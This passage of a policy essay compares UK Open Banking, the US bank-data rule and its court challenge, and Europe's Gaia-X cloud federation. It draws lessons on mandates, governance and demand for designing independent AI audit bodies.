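These figures overstate the number of people. Open Banking Limited (2025) counts connections because it can't identify someone who uses the service through more than one brand. Finextra's description of 15 million users as "nearly one in three adults" is therefore too high. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Impact Report* more cautiously estimates that one in five consumers and businesses used Open Banking in March 2025, up from one in 17 four years earlier. The number of connections also fell by about 800,000, or 4.2 percent, from May to June 2026.

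Open Banking Limited also reports 2.81 billion API calls for June 2026, or about five a day for every connection. Most people check a budgeting app far less often than that, so many of the calls must be automatic updates. The number of calls is therefore a better measure of the load on the banks' systems than of customers' interest.

Even so, Open Banking is now in routine use. Customers made 40 million payments through it in June 2026, and Open Banking Limited counted 145 outside providers with live services in 2025. These providers help keep the standard working, because a firm whose product depends on a bank's interface notices quickly when the interface breaks and has good reason to complain.

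### The inquiry into the implementation body

The nine banks paid for the implementation body, but according to the Open Banking Implementation Entity, the CMA determined its governance, composition and budget. The banks were funding a service that helped competitors win their customers. In Katz and Shapiro's model, large firms would veto such a standard, but the CMA's order took away that veto without compensating the banks.

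In 2020 an anonymous whistleblower complained to the CMA about how Open Banking Limited was run. *Investigation of Open Banking Limited* (White, 2021) reports on the independent inquiry that followed, for which a law firm conducted 61 interviews with 49 people. The inquiry found that contractors generally declared their conflicts of interest, but managers did not handle them properly. Some senior staff were also directors of companies with potentially competing interests. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone took part in a decision where they had a conflict, and Crowdfund Insider's *Open Banking Implementation in UK Could be Improved by Stronger Leadership, Oversight* reports that the inquiry found no exploitation for private gain.

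The CMA's *Update on Open Banking* says the Open Banking Implementation Entity had not properly investigated serious allegations of bullying, harassment, discrimination and victimisation. The inquiry concluded that the trustee at the time had failed to ensure proper management. It also held the CMA and the nine banks jointly responsible for not putting stronger governance in place, according to Financial Institutions News' *CMA report on allegations at the Open Banking Implementation Entity* (2021).

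White's partial explanation is that the founders expected a short-term project, so they staffed it entirely with contractors, and people with the right skills were hard to find. The trustee's job was also unusually broad, since one person ran the body, supervised the banks and advised the regulator. However, witnesses often contradicted one another and documents were scarce. The inquiry also made no finding on whether the banks had obeyed the order or whether Open Banking was a proportionate remedy.

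A second review, Baker's *Open Banking Lessons Learned Review* (2022), looked at the CMA's own part. According to Financial Institutions News' *CMA publishes report on lessons learned review of Open Banking remedy* (2022), it concluded that the technology worked, but that the CMA had not fully anticipated the project's scale and complexity, or foreseen key risks in how the body would be governed.

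The CMA appointed a new trustee and rewrote the rules on governance and funding. Use of Open Banking kept growing throughout, though poor management may have slowed it. The CMA's order was designed for a project with an end date, but a standard needs a permanent organisation to run it. In January 2026 Open Banking Limited (2026) was still calling for long-term structures, and the group designing its successor did not appoint a chair until that September.

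### The American standard and the blocked rule

In the United States, apps often got bank data without the bank's cooperation. Customers gave an app their usernames and passwords, and its software logged in as them and copied what was on the screen. This method, called screen scraping, works with any bank that has a website, but it gives the app far more access than it needs and makes it hard for the bank to tell a customer from a program.

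Banks therefore had a reason to offer something better. The Financial Data Exchange, a nonprofit whose members include banks and technology companies, maintains a free API standard for sharing financial data in the US and Canada. Its *114 Million Reasons to Keep Moving Forward on Industry-Led Standard* (2025) reports 114 million customer connections through the standard in April 2025, up from 76 million a year earlier. That is about 30 connections for every 100 people in the two countries, while Britain had about 19 active users per 100 in March 2025. Connections and users are different measures, since an American with accounts at three banks might count three times, but the voluntary standard was plainly in wide use.

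But it had not replaced screen scraping. The same announcement says tens of millions of consumers and small businesses in North America were still sharing their login details. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* (2025) notes that API connections are most common at larger banks and relatively more expensive for smaller ones.

The American case is also imperfect evidence of what an industry does without a mandate. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010, already required financial companies to give customers access to their own data, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The Congressional Research Service says some firms started sharing data partly because they expected regulation.

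The CFPB finished its rule in October 2024. The rule would require banks to share data, including up to 24 months of transactions, with third parties that a customer authorised, and would bar them from charging for it. The largest banks would have to comply first and the smallest in 2030. In January 2025 the agency recognised the Financial Data Exchange as its first standard-setting body, according to Reg Report's *Bureau eyes new proposal on 'open banking'* (2025).

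Banking groups sued on the day the CFPB finalised the rule. After the presidential administration changed, the CFPB told the court that the rule was unlawful, then decided to rewrite it. A fintech industry association joined the case to defend the rule. On 29 October 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky blocked enforcement until the CFPB had finished reconsidering the rule (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025).

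The court thought the banks were likely to win, mainly because the law limits who can request the data. It defines a consumer to include an "agent, trustee, or representative". The fintech association argued that an authorised app was a representative in the ordinary sense of the word. The court read "representative" alongside "agent" and "trustee", both of whom owe a duty of loyalty, and concluded that the word probably did not cover a commercial app. This suggests that a legislature that wants outsiders to have access should name them in the law.

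The deadlines were another weakness. The rule relied on "consensus standards" from private bodies to show what compliance meant, but banks might have to comply before those standards existed. The fintech association replied that the standards were only one indication of compliance and that the CFPB had reasonably set the deadlines by bank size. The court found the banks' objection reasonable. Britain had avoided this problem by ordering British banks to write the standard as well as follow it.

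While the rule was in doubt, JPMorgan, the largest US bank, began to charge for access to customer data. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access* (2025) reported in July that the bank wanted hundreds of millions of dollars in fees from data aggregators, the companies that connect banks to apps. By November it had signed agreements with Plaid, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, which together accounted for more than 95 percent of the data requests on its systems, according to The MortgagePoint's *JPMorgan Chase, Fintechs Agree on Data Payments* (2025).

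JPMorgan's complaint about the volume of requests was fair. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bank argued that many requests came from a permission the customer had given once, when opening an account, rather than from anything the customer was doing at the time. The British figure of five calls a day per connection makes this plausible. A secure interface also costs money to run.

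But cost may not fully explain the fees. The court cited a CFPB estimate that compliance would cost banks up to $47 million a year. JPMorgan's first demand would have been several times its compliance costs even if it alone had to pay that full amount. It also wanted the highest fees from payment companies, which compete with the cards that earn banks money. The final prices are secret, so outsiders can't tell how far they exceed the cost.

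In August 2026 the CFPB sent a replacement rule to the White House for review. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) reported that the proposal's contents were not yet public and that fees were the most contested issue. The shared American standard had survived the loss of its mandate, but the price of access now depended on private negotiation, which favours banks with many customers.

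### Gaia-X: a federation of volunteers

Germany's economy minister announced Gaia-X in October 2019, and France joined the following year. Both governments worried that European companies depended too heavily on American cloud providers. Twenty-two French and German companies and organisations founded an association in Brussels to write common rules. The association had more than 300 members by late 2021.

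Gaia-X sets rules meant to let customers compare cloud providers, move between them and share data on agreed terms. It does not run a cloud of its own. A provider publishes a signed, machine-readable description of its service, stating, for example, where it stores data and which security certificates it holds. Software called federation services confirms participants' identities, lists services in a searchable catalogue, records the terms on which companies exchange data, and checks descriptions against the rules. Companies such as T-Systems and Aruba run "clearing houses" that perform these checks and issue a digital credential to services that pass.

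Services can also earn one of three labels. Level 1 covers basic requirements for data protection, security and transparency. Level 2 adds stricter security and the option of keeping data in Europe. Level 3 requires that the data stay in Europe and that the provider be protected from foreign governments' legal demands, a condition American companies would struggle to meet.

A clearing house can confirm that a description is complete and its signatures are valid. It can't tell from the description whether a provider keeps its data in Frankfurt, so the higher labels depend on outside certificates. British testers, by contrast, can send a request to a bank's interface and check the response.

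People argued constantly about who should belong to Gaia-X. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba and Huawei all joined, although only companies with European headquarters could sit on the board. Critics objected that Europe had invited the companies it wanted to depend on less. Scaleway, a French cloud provider and founding member, left in November 2021, arguing that the project had strayed from its purpose and was reinforcing an unequal market. Supporters replied that rules for connecting clouds would be little use if they excluded the providers most European companies already used. Both sides had a point, because the members had never settled whether Gaia-X should connect the existing market or build an alternative to it.

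The best-known working example is Catena-X, a car industry network whose founders include BMW, Mercedes-Benz, SAP and Siemens. Its commercial operator started operating in 2023. Manufacturers and suppliers use the network to trace parts and calculate products' carbon footprints without putting all their data in one place. They have good reason to take part, because a carmaker that needs to trace a faulty component can make data sharing a condition of its contracts, and EU law will require digital "passports" for electric-car batteries from February 2027.

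Gaia-X's defenders cite Catena-X as proof that the approach works. They also say that critics fault Gaia-X for not building a European Amazon, which was never its goal, and that newer data-sharing projects have reused its rules and vocabulary. This defence has some merit, but Catena-X has its own association, software and certification scheme, as well as German government funding, so it is hard to say how much of its progress depended on Gaia-X. A company can join Gaia-X without ever exchanging data under its rules, so membership shows only endorsement.

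### Power, tests and demand

| | UK Open Banking | US bank data | Gaia-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the standard | A body the banks had to create, under the CMA | Financial Data Exchange | An association in Brussels |
| Deadline | January 2018, then a changing timetable | Set by a federal rule that a court blocked | None that binds every member |
| How conformance is checked | Automated tests and published performance | Against a shared specification, with no federal rule in force | Checks of signed descriptions, plus certificates for higher labels |
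| Who pays | The nine banks | Banks and technology companies, with fees for some access | Members, with public grants for early work |
| Who wants the data | Customers and the firms that serve them | Customers and the firms that serve them | Depends on the industry |

All three standards have a named owner, so that can't explain why their results differ. The British owner could report a late bank to a regulator with the power to act. The American and Brussels owners can improve their specifications but can't make a reluctant company use them.

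Compulsory funding kept the British implementation body going even though the banks that paid for it had reason to resent it, but the funding did not ensure good management. An AI audit body with guaranteed money from developers would need the controls that the British body lacked, including permanent staff, a clear process for conflicts of interest, and a chair who doesn't also supervise the companies.

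Demand from users of the data may matter even more than the mandate. Data sharing spread on both sides of the Atlantic where firms had products to sell that relied on the data, and Gaia-X's clearest success came in an industry whose largest buyers wanted information from their suppliers. The American case suggests that such demand can spread a common format without a mandate, but that it does not guarantee access on equal terms.

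The type of data probably mattered too. Every current account has a balance and a list of transactions, so banks could agree on a format fairly easily. Gaia-X tried to serve farms, hospitals and factories with one set of rules. AI developers' model interfaces may be similar enough for a standard like the one for banks, but their decision logs and risk assessments vary much more.

### A customer's records and a company's conduct

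Open Banking makes banks share information about their customers when the customers ask, but it does not open the banks themselves to examination. An app can see that a customer paid her rent on Tuesday, but not why the bank refused her a loan or how often its fraud checks fail. When regulators want that information, they use their powers to demand documents and question staff rather than the Open Banking interface.

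For this reason, an AI audit can't rely on user consent the way open banking relies on customer consent. A bank customer can authorise access to her own account, but a chatbot user can't authorise an auditor to read the developer's internal risk assessments. The developer has to agree to that access, or a law has to require it.

Errors are also easier to catch in banking than in AI audits. A customer can check the balance her bank sends to an app against her statement, but an AI auditor usually has no second copy of a developer's records.

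Screen scraping gave American banks another reason to cooperate, because outsiders could get the data anyway and a proper interface was safer. AI developers face much less of this pressure. Outsiders can query a public model as often as its terms allow, but they can't scrape its weights, an unreleased version or the minutes of a safety meeting.

Like the hospitals that share data through OMOP, the banks ran little risk of exposing their own misconduct. Yet some British banks were years late, and American banks went to court. AI developers may well resist harder, because they would be under examination themselves.
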